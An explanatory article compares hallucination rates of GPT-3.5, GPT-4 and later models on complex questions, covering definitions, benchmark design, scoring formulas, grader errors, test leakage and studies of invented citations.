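# Do newer language models hallucinate less? GPT-4, its predecessors and its successors on complex questions

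## What is a hallucination, and which models are being compared?

Large language models are programs that answer questions by generating text. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by any source available to the model. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, claimed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 hallucinates less than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and made the same claim about GPT-5 in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025).

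A model asked to recommend a straightforward test for hallucination and cite a source might recommend SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and cite the 2024 paper that introduced it. It might describe the questions as challenging, diverse in topic and covering "time-sensitive knowledge". *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of long answers with citations, uses this description as its example of a hallucination. The cited paper exists, and the questions are challenging and diverse, but the claim that they cover time-sensitive knowledge is false.

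In fact, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite rule. The SimpleQA question writers had to pick questions whose answers would never change. They could ask who Meredith's partner is in Season 13 of the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, but not who her partner is without naming a season. A reader who looks up the reference will find it, with the right authors and year, and will probably stop there. The false detail is also plausible because another test, FreshQA, does cover fast-changing facts. To catch the error, the reader has to check how the SimpleQA questions were written.

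Errors like this one are much harder to count than wrong dates, so it is harder to tell whether newer models make fewer of them. Three questions need separate answers: whether GPT-4's successors hallucinate less than it did, which kinds of question still have high error rates, and how reliable the measurements are.

### Hallucination and abstention

OpenAI divided GPT-4's hallucinations into two types, open-domain and closed-domain. An open-domain hallucination is a false statement about the world, made without a supplied source text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer naming Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. A closed-domain hallucination is information that the model adds or distorts after the user has told it to use only a supplied text. In another example from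 the paper, a model summarizing a news article writes that a company's revenue beat analysts' expectations, when the article reported that it missed them.

A closed-domain hallucination can be true. If a summary gives the chief executive's age correctly but the article never mentions it, the addition is still unsupported. Liu and colleagues give another example, in which a user supplies a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who tests general knowledge might call it correct. A claim that some technique cuts hallucinations by 40% therefore means little unless the testers say what they checked the answers against.

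A model abstains when it outputs "I don't know" or declines to answer instead of guessing, and abstentions are not hallucinations. OpenAI gives the example of a question about a stranger's birthday. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. An abstention has no chance of being right, but it doesn't mislead anyone.

Researchers differ on how to classify hedged wrong answers. A model asked which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup might give the right name and add that it thinks a second player scored too, but is not sure. Wei and colleagues grade that answer as incorrect because the second name contradicts the correct answer, even though it is hedged. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word hallucination for confident errors and put low-confidence answers in the same category as "I don't know". A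 model that learned to hedge its wrong answers would therefore hallucinate less by Kim, Gal and colleagues' definition, but Wei and colleagues would still grade those answers as incorrect.

### Neighbouring kinds of error

Mistakes in arithmetic or logic usually don't count as hallucinations. Fan and colleagues treat an output of 1 + 1 = 3 as faulty reasoning, and OpenAI listed invented facts and reasoning errors as separate faults of GPT-4. But usage varies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked several models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and got answers as high as 7. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's article of the same name, they class these answers as hallucinations that contradict the user's prompt. Miscounting letters looks more like a failure of procedure than an invented fact, so the narrower usage seems better, though not every published test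 follows it.

Outdated knowledge is a separate problem. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo. The answer is wrong, since Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it is consistent with the model's training data. Both kinds of error misinform the user, but they need different remedies. Newer information can correct an outdated answer, while a model that invents things needs to abstain more often. SimpleQA largely avoids the problem of outdated knowledge by asking only questions whose answers should not change over time and that could be answered by the end of 2023.

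A model with web search can also fail because the search returned irrelevant pages, which Fan and colleagues treat as a retrieval error. If the model then invents the missing figure, that is still a hallucination.

Deliberate deception requires an aim to mislead, and a false statement alone is not evidence of one. Some researchers prefer the term confabulation, a clinical word for the false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. Kim and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation than deception for cases where a model gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. They found that rewording a question corrects some wrong answers and never corrects others, and they compare the correctable ones to a well-known honest mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that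 the ark was Noah's.

Some critics object to the word "hallucination". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which introduces a way to measure how reliable users find a model, traces the term to psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception with no external stimulus. It also records a philosophical objection that a language model does not misperceive anything, because it is indifferent to truth. OpenAI kept the word in 2023 but warned in a footnote that it may make models seem too human.

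### A narrower definition, and why it is hard to apply

Some researchers would leave truth out of the definition. Bang and colleagues count output as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the training data or with the text the model was given. They call whether the output matches the world "factuality" and think it should be tested separately. Their definition is appealing because it isolates what the model did with the information it had.

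Outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, so Bang and colleagues draw their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most leading models trained on it. Fan and colleagues accept the definition but object to this workaround. A long answer may rest on another document the model also saw, so a mismatch with Wikipedia is weak evidence of hallucination. They instead make the model cite its sources and then check the citations. This is practical, but it changes what counts as a hallucination, because a true statement with a wrong reference now qualifies. The broad definition, which covers any false or unsupported statement, is cruder, but anyone can apply it by checking an answer against the facts or the cited page.

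Researchers do not yet agree on how to define hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work.

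Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, but the meaning of "extrinsic" varies. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the supplied text, which makes them a form of closed-domain hallucination. "Extrinsic" first described statements that the supplied text could neither confirm nor refute. Bang and colleagues use it for statements that conflict with the training data, and Kalai and colleagues for statements that conflict with the training data or with reality.

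### The models in order

The comparison starts with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The table lists OpenAI's main releases alongside those of its two closest rivals, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google (which makes Gemini).

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic and Google |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT (November 2022), GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Claude 2 (July 2023), Gemini 1.0 (December 2023) |
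| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), o1 (preview in September, full version in December) | Gemini 1.5 (February), Claude 3 (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) |
| January–July 2025 | GPT-4.5 (February), o3 and o4-mini (April) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), Claude 4 (May) |
| August–December 2025 | GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.2 (December) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September), Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro (November) |

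OpenAI updated the GPT-5 line in 2026 with releases such as GPT-5.4. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic and Google also replaced their 2025 models that year. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and rivals of similar ability from 2023 and 2024 are close enough to treat as one group, the GPT-4-class models.

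Four factors account for much of the difference between these systems. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. This gives it fluent language and most of its factual knowledge, up to a cutoff date, which for GPT-4 was September 2021. Later training uses people's judgements of sample answers to make the model better at following instructions and giving responses that users want. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, so they can work through a problem and detect mistakes. Web search gives a model pages to cite and text that wasn't in its training data.

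These additions have made model names less exact. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) note in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* that OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a system made up of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chooses between them based on the conversation. Two testers who report a score for "GPT-5" may therefore have measured different things. Fan and colleagues deal with this by listing GPT-5.2 three times: without reasoning, with reasoning, and with reasoning plus web search. When testers don't specify the setting, a difference in scores between generations may be due to the settings they used.

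### What makes a query complex

A complex query has at least one of four sources of difficulty, which do not include length. The nine-word SimpleQA question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is hard because it needs rare knowledge. Few texts mention the answer (Michio Sugeno), and a model can't work it out from a general pattern. Spelling follows rules that a model can learn from millions of examples, as OpenAI notes, but no such rules determine a fact like a pet's birthday. A fact that is rare in one model's training data may also be common in another's.

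Other questions need several steps. In one legal question that Fan and colleagues use, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness would testify that, the night before the alleged crime, the mechanic spoke of going to visit his mother in a city 1,000 miles away. The model has to decide whether this testimony is admissible. A good answer has to recognise the mechanic's statement as possible hearsay, find the exception for statements of intention, and apply it to these facts. A false statement at any step can make the rest of the answer wrong.

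The third difficulty is that some questions have a false premise or, like unsolved scientific problems, no available answer. Fan and colleagues, for example, asked models for the official elevation of Mount Everbriar, a peak that does not exist. The right response to such questions is to reject the premise or abstain. A model that gives an elevation has hallucinated, however reasonable the number looks.

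Long answers with sources are the fourth case, and the SimpleQA example belongs to it. The reference for any claim in such an answer may not exist as cited, or it may exist but not support the claim. Difficulties can also combine, since a referenced answer on a point of law may involve both rare cases and several steps of argument. It is far from obvious whether results on short questions carry over to such answers, and Wei and colleagues, whose test contains only short questions, left that open.

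## How are hallucination rates measured, and what can distort a comparison?

To estimate a hallucination rate, researchers give a model a set of questions, decide which answers are wrong and divide the number of wrong answers by some total. The choices made at each step can change the result of a comparison. Short answers are the easiest to check because each contains only one fact to compare with a reference.

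### Short-answer tests

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, each with a single short answer. Wei and colleagues had one person write each question with a reference answer and a second person answer it independently. They kept the question only if the two answers matched. A version of ChatGPT compares the tested model's answers with the reference answers and marks each one correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades.

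The questions are hard by design. The writers saw four OpenAI models' answers to each draft question and could keep it only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4, but towards the end the team replaced one with GPT-3.5 to include some easier questions. GPT-4o later got 38% of the questions right and 61% wrong. Because a related model had already got each question wrong, those figures don't measure how often GPT-4o is wrong in ordinary use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a newer collection of factuality tests, starts from questions that interest many users, but it also keeps only the ones that are hard for models.

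Some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong or incomplete. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, examined the answers that didn't match the reference, and estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. One faulty question had two right answers, because the Pacific National Exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found further problems and cut the test to 1,000 questions. For example, the original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates and questions that shared a source page, balanced the topics, corrected some reference answers and dropped questions on which reliable sources disagreed. They also dropped 809 questions because the publishers of the source pages restrict how AI companies use their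 sites.

SimpleQA Verified also changed the grading rules. SimpleQA required numbers to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. When a model answered that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, the original rules counted this as an error because the reference answer was 8,282. SimpleQA Verified accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

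The rules for hedged answers also changed. Under the original rules, a hedged answer is incorrect if any part of it is wrong. Under the revised rules, an answer that lists several candidates without choosing one, such as three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's children, counts as not attempted. The same answer can therefore count as a hallucination on one version of the test and an abstention on the other.

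### From grades to rates

Suppose that, out of *N* questions, a model answers *c* correctly and *i* incorrectly, and abstains on *a*. Some tests also count *p* partly correct answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test from the company Artificial Analysis, uses this grade for answers that are accurate but not precise enough. If a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8, then 25 is partly correct.

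The table applies five measures to an invented example with 1,000 questions. The older model gets 300 right and 350 wrong, and abstains on 350. The newer model gets 600 right and 320 wrong, and abstains on 80. Neither gives a partly correct answer.

| Measure | Formula | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 30% | 60% |
| Wrong-answer share | i / N | 35% | 32% |
| Error rate on attempts | i / (c + p + i) | 54% | 35% |
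| AA hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 50% | 80% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | −5 | +28 |

The newer model gives 300 more right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones, yet its AA hallucination rate is 80%, compared with 50% for the older model. This is because Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. The older model had 700 such questions and abstained on 350, while the newer model had 400 and abstained on 80. The newer model is more likely to guess when it can't produce the right answer, but that situation comes up much less often.

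The AA rate is useful to someone who wants to know whether a model will decline to answer when it lacks a correct one, for example because it should then run a web search. The rate's name makes it easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are false. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions that the model did not get fully correct gives the share of all questions that it answered wrongly. Jackson and colleagues report a rate of 81% for GPT-5, which had an accuracy of 39%, so the model answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly (81% of 61%).

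OpenAI instead uses "hallucination rate" to mean the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, a technical report that accompanies a release, OpenAI (2025) described the rate as how often the model hallucinated and gave no denominator. The denominator is clear from its later article on hallucination, where abstentions, right answers and wrong answers add up to 100%. By this measure, the GPT-5 reasoning model had a rate of 40% on SimpleQA, with an accuracy of 55%. By Artificial Analysis's formula, the same answers would give a rate of about 89%.

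Accuracy alone can mislead in the opposite direction. OpenAI compared two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If a test reports only accuracy, a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

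Wei and colleagues tried to solve this with an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right. They pointed out a loophole, which is that a guess raises the expected F-score whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The threshold is in fact even lower. The F-score equals 2c / (2c + 2i + a), where c, i and a are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, so a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38%, so any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.

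Subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer closes the loophole. The net score subtracts one point, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of nine points, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested managed that. The choice of penalty is somewhat arbitrary, but it doesn't change which model wins in the invented example, because the newer model has more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Oddly, a model that abstains on every question gets a net score of zero, and Jackson and colleagues calculated that such a model would have come fourth among the 36 they tested.

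The right measure of hallucination depends on what the reader wants to know. The error rate on attempts is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to believe an answer, while the wrong-answer share is better for judging whether a new model will give fewer false answers than the old one to the same questions. Either should be reported with accuracy, because a model can lower both by declining to answer anything difficult.

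### Long-answer tests

A long answer can contain dozens of statements, most of them true, so grading it as simply right or wrong would lose a lot of information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a method for biographies that later tests have largely followed:

1. They asked a model to write a biography of each of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and set aside the cases where it declined.
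2. They split each biography into short statements containing one piece of information each. An earlier OpenAI model, InstructGPT, drafted the split and people revised it.
3. Other people checked each relevant statement against Wikipedia and labelled it supported or not supported.
4. They calculated the share of supported statements in each biography and averaged the results.

ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023, meaning that 58% of its statements were supported. Min and colleagues found that about 32% were unsupported and 10% were irrelevant, so the score does not mean that 42% were false. A statement can be irrelevant because it depends on an earlier unsupported statement.

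The method assumes that people can agree on whether Wikipedia supports a statement, that Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself, and that every statement matters equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions. Equal weighting is the hardest to defend, because a wrong middle name counts as much as an invented criminal conviction.

FActScore also does not measure omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the line of succession but never explains how she got back into it and became queen. Every statement in it could be true, but a reader would still miss a central part of the story. They therefore recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of statements alongside the score.

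Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic grader. It finds relevant Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to judge whether each statement is true. Their best versions came within two percentage points of the human scores. But a grader can get the average right while misjudging many individual statements. A version that used ChatGPT as the judge was better at checking single statements than one built on a smaller model, but it overestimated the overall score because most of its mistakes were in the same direction. The smaller model's mistakes went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

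LongFact, from 2024, covers a wider range of subjects. A language model wrote its prompts, which ask for detailed answers about specific things, such as people and places, or about broad concepts. Its grader, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. According to Fan and colleagues, a language model first splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

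The source that a grader searches can affect the result. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search to save money, and found little effect on the results overall. The two graders' counts had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims but only 0.82 for unsupported claims. The second figure matters more here because hallucination rates depend on unsupported claims.

### How answer length changes the rates

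Testers can report the share of individual claims that are false (the claim-level rate) or the share of answers with at least one false claim (the response-level rate). These rates can differ widely for the same model. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are false and each answer contains 20 claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 claims are true is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%, so about 33% of answers would contain at least one false claim.

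Errors are rarely independent, because one false statement often leads to another. If all the false claims fell in answers that were entirely false, only 2% of answers would be affected. If each fell in a different answer, 40% of answers would be affected. A claim-level rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many answers are free of false claims.

At the same claim-level rate, a longer answer is more likely to contain at least one false claim. If a newer model halves the claim-level rate from 2% to 1% but writes 40 claims per answer instead of 20, its chance of at least one false claim is still 33%. A company could accurately report that the model's hallucination rate had halved, while its users found errors in as many answers as before. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT were about equally precise in biographies, but GPT-4 wrote 61 statements per biography and ChatGPT wrote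 37. At equal precision, each GPT-4 biography would contain about 65% more unsupported statements, along with 65% more supported ones.

Length also affects the claim-level rate. Min and colleagues found that statements near the end of a biography were less likely to be true. They suggest this is because biographies tend to begin with facts that are common in training data, such as nationality and profession, and because early errors carry over into later statements. A model could therefore lower its claim-level rate by writing shorter biographies.

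OpenAI published both rates for answers to prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use. GPT-4o made errors, including minor ones, in 12.9% of its claims, and GPT-5's fast model did so in 9.6%. The share of answers with a major error fell further, from 20.6% to 11.6%, but this rate excludes minor errors. The average number of correct claims per answer also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9. Shorter answers leave less room for error, which may explain a small part of the improvement.

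SAFE's designers introduced a score called F1@K to stop models from gaining by writing less. It combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, measured against a target, K. With the target of 32 that Bang and colleagues used, an answer with ten claims, all true, scores 48%, while an answer with 32 true claims and eight false ones scores 89%. In their test, 65% of Claude 3 Haiku's claims were supported and only 57% of Claude 3 Sonnet's, but the two models had almost the same F1@32 because Sonnet's answers contained more information. F1@K is a reasonable measure of how informative and accurate an answer is, but it can rise without hallucination falling.

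### Errors by graders and in reference answers

SAFE checks claims against only the short extracts that a search engine returns. As Fan and colleagues point out, it may call a true claim unsupported because the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the page. It can also accept a false claim because an extract is worded ambiguously. Fan and colleagues compared SAFE with two people who checked about 120 claims from answers to research questions. SAFE agreed with the people 82% of the time on whether a source supported the claim, while the two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. For their own test, they built a grader that uses full pages.

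OpenAI's graders use web search as well. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the grader for ChatGPT-style conversations agreed with people on 75% of claims. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That may well be right, but the claim that the grader is accurate then depends on OpenAI's own reading of the disputed cases. For LongFact and FActScore prompts, the grader was o3, which was also one of the models under test.

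A grader's mistakes can distort a comparison even when it checks both models in the same way. Suppose a grader catches every false claim but also marks 3% of true claims as false. A model that is wrong on 4% of its claims will appear to be wrong on about 7%, and one that is wrong on 1% will appear to be wrong on about 4%. A fourfold improvement then looks like less than a twofold one. The better models become, the more of their measured error rate comes from the grader. The grader's mistakes can also favour one model, for instance if its claims concern better-documented subjects that are easier to confirm.

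Faulty reference answers can also distort a comparison. If 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, a model that answered every question correctly could still be marked wrong on up to 3% of the test. This matters much more for a model that gets 5% wrong than for one that gets 60% wrong.

### Leaked questions, saturation and new versions

Once a test is public, its questions can end up in training data. A model that has seen the answers will do better on the test without becoming more reliable elsewhere. Bang and colleagues concluded that this had happened to TruthfulQA, an older test of common misconceptions that also has some wrong reference answers. They generate new questions each time they run their own test. The research group Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified on new models itself, and it writes on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that it suspects one of them, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, had seen the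 questions.

Testers can check for leaks by keeping some questions private. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience. Leaks would raise the scores on the public questions, but the average net score was 0.2 points lower on those than on the private ones. This is fairly good evidence that leaks have not distorted that test so far, at least for the group as a whole.

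A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer separate them. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5's reasoning model gets 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so a better model has almost no room to improve on that score. LongFact is also nearly saturated. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 reasoning model's claim-level hallucination rates on LongFact's two sets of prompts were 1.1% and 1.4%, even without browsing. A low rate on a saturated test shows that models have become good at that kind of question, but it doesn't show how they do on harder ones.

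Testers deal with saturation by changing the test, which makes new scores no longer comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience in October 2026, and most models' net scores fell, although the models had not changed. Anyone who compared a new model's score on the revised test with an old model's score on the original could mistake the effect of the revision for a decline in performance.

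Models can also change while keeping the same name. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 had an accuracy of 49% and a hallucination rate of 51% on SimpleQA. In August, the *GPT-5 System Card* reported an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 46% for o3 on a test it also called SimpleQA. OpenAI cautioned that its figures for older models came from their latest versions and might differ from those at launch. GPT-5's reasoning model had a hallucination rate of 40%, 11 points below o3's April figure but only 6 points below its August figure. The August comparison is fairer because OpenAI ran both models at about the same time, but an account of GPT-5's improvement could use either number.

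### Search, instructions and private tests

Web search can change a model's results more than a new generation does. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools get nearly everything right on SimpleQA Verified, while the best model without them scored 56%. In OpenAI's tests on FActScore prompts, the GPT-5 reasoning model's claim-level hallucination rate was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. Comparing an older model without search to a newer one with it would count the benefit of search as an improvement in the model. Testers should turn search on to measure how reliable a product is, since that is how people use it, but they need to use the same setting for both models to find out whether the underlying model has improved.

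The instructions in the prompt have a similar effect on abstention. Jackson and colleagues tell each model to answer only if it is confident and say that abstaining is better than being wrong. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has instead told models not to abstain when it runs SimpleQA Verified, and it has withdrawn its earlier scores. Before that, when the prompt contained only the question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 64% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Epoch AI's new scores are a better measure of what models know, but a worse guide to how often they would mislead a user who typed in only the question.

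Outsiders cannot repeat some of the most relevant tests. OpenAI's test conversations, which are based on ChatGPT use, are closer to what people ask than a quiz about obscure awards, and because the prompts are private, they are less likely to leak into other companies' training data. But outsiders can't check how OpenAI chose the prompts or whether the grader treated each model fairly, and OpenAI decides which results to publish. The tests are still useful evidence when OpenAI runs two of its own models on the same prompts with the same grader, but they are weaker evidence about how its models compare with those of other companies.

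### Tests built from an older model's failures

A test can favour a new model because of where the questions came from. For example, two equally good models, A and B, might each fail on 100 out of 1,000 prompts, including 30 that both fail on.

Now suppose that A is the current product, and its developer tests B on the 100 prompts that A failed. If A repeats its mistakes, it fails on all 100, while B fails only on the 30 that both models get wrong. The developer could report that B makes 70% fewer errors than A on difficult prompts, which would be true of those 100 prompts even though B is no better overall. If the developer had collected B's failures instead, A would have appeared to make 70% fewer errors.

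Conversations in which users flagged an older model's errors are useful for checking whether a new model repeats known mistakes, but they leave out prompts that the old model handled well and the new one gets wrong. A fair comparison needs prompts that testers chose without regard to either model's failures, or equal numbers of failures from both.

SimpleQA has a milder form of the same bias, since its writers kept questions that at least one OpenAI model had answered wrongly. Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models to see whether the questions were hard only for GPT-4's family. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right and GPT-4o got 38%, so the questions seem to be hard for models in general. Comparisons with newer models could still be somewhat biased against GPT-4-class models.

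*SimpleQA Verified* hints at how large the effect can be. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on the new test than on the original, while GPT-5's was 1.8 points higher, so GPT-5's lead grew from about 12 points to more than 17. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 lost at least four points each. Selection may not be the whole explanation, because Haas and colleagues also changed the mix of topics and corrected reference answers. But the models that lost the most were GPT-4o, which was used to choose the questions, and the two Claude models, which are successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

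## Did GPT-4 hallucinate less than GPT-3.5?

OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Comparing them is still a good place to start, because OpenAI made a specific claim about the two models and outside researchers then tested both on the same tasks, including some hard ones.

### What OpenAI claimed in March 2023

According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. In its public announcement, OpenAI cited a larger figure, saying that GPT-4 scored "40% higher" on its internal adversarial factuality tests, which are designed to draw out false answers.

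The 19-point rise and the 40% increase seem to be the same result. If so, the score rose from about 47.5% (19 divided by 0.4) to about 66.5%, and the share of unsatisfactory answers fell from about 52.5% to 33.5%, a drop of a little over a third. That is a large improvement, but GPT-4 would still have failed on about one in three of these questions.

The 29-point figure is harder to interpret because OpenAI gave no starting score. It could mean that about half of GPT-4's answers still failed (a rise from 20% to 49%) or that almost none did (a rise from 70% to 99%).

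The tests may also have favoured GPT-4. For the open-domain test, OpenAI collected real-world examples flagged as false, reviewed them and wrote a correct version where it could. If the false answers came from ChatGPT, as they probably did, the test was biased against the older model because it was built from that model's failures. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false, so part of the training resembled the test.

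The closed-domain test had a different weakness, which was that GPT-4 did some of the grading, alongside people. It had also helped to produce its own training data:

1. GPT-4 answered a prompt and then listed any hallucinations in its answer.
2. If it found some, it rewrote the answer without them.
3. It checked the new answer, and repeated the process up to five times if it still found hallucinations.
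4. OpenAI used the original and corrected answers as a pair, to train the model to prefer the corrected one.

This is a sensible way to reduce hallucinations, but if GPT-4 tended to miss a certain kind of error, the training would not have removed it and the automatic grading would not have counted it. Human graders would have caught some of these errors. OpenAI didn't say how much of the 29-point gain was measured with each grading method.

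Outsiders could not repeat either test because OpenAI did not publish the questions. It also did not say how often each model declined to answer, so some of the gain could have come from GPT-4 declining more often. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety, so it was hard to work out what had caused the improvement.

### TruthfulQA before and after feedback training

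OpenAI also reported results on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a public test of common misconceptions, in which the options include tempting false answers. Asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, GPT-4 correctly chose "yes" rather than repeating the proverb that you can't. But when asked for the surname of an American guitarist and singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins.

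The most informative result is the one from before GPT-4's training on human feedback. At that stage, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. After the training there was a large gap between them, and OpenAI said that its work on hallucinations had raised accuracy to around 60%, from 30% for an earlier version. On this test, then, most of the gain came from teaching the model which answers to prefer, and rather little came from the additional knowledge it had picked up in pretraining. (The later training also made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to whether it was right.)

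OpenAI acknowledged that it had not checked whether TruthfulQA questions appeared in the feedback data. Bang and colleagues later concluded that the test had leaked into training data, which makes this more of a concern. The result is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 had become better at rejecting popular misconceptions, but it is little evidence of how well the model handled obscure facts.

### Invented references

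References are easier to check than most claims, because the cited work either exists or it doesn't. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers of the kind American universities assign to first-year students (*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, 2023). The topics included the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They searched databases, library catalogues and publishers' websites for all 636 works the models had cited.

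GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's contained a substantive error, such as a wrong year or page number, compared with 24% of GPT-4's. Together, these figures imply that about 26% of GPT-3.5's references were both real and free of substantive errors, compared with about 62% of GPT-4's.

GPT-4 also cited almost twice as many works per paper, so the number of invented references fell by less than the rate did, from about 2.9 per paper to 1.8. GPT-4 did not improve on book chapters. Both models invented 70% of the chapters they cited, although the samples were small (10 chapters for GPT-3.5 and 23 for GPT-4).

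Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, found a much bigger difference. They asked both models for 20 influential articles on each of 25 topics in psychology, ranging from bias and discrimination to the use of one particular psychological test to predict dental outcomes. Two people checked the references without knowing which model had produced them. They counted a reference as a hallucination if it was wholly invented or had a serious fault, such as the wrong authors. Of the 500 references each model presented as real, 36.0% of GPT-3.5's were hallucinations, compared with 5.4% of GPT-4's.

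Those figures exclude references that the model flagged as possibly not real. When Lehr and colleagues included them, 39% of GPT-3.5's references and 23% of GPT-4's were fictional. GPT-4 had attached warnings to 84% of its fictional references (about 145 of 172), and GPT-3.5 to only 12% (about 25 of 205).

GPT-4 invented somewhat fewer references and was far more likely to warn the user when it did. If only references presented as fact count as hallucinations, the 5.4% is the right figure and the improvement is very large. Someone who wanted a list of real articles would care more about the 23%. The warnings were fairly indiscriminate, since the published percentages imply that around 100 of the references GPT-4 hedged were real.

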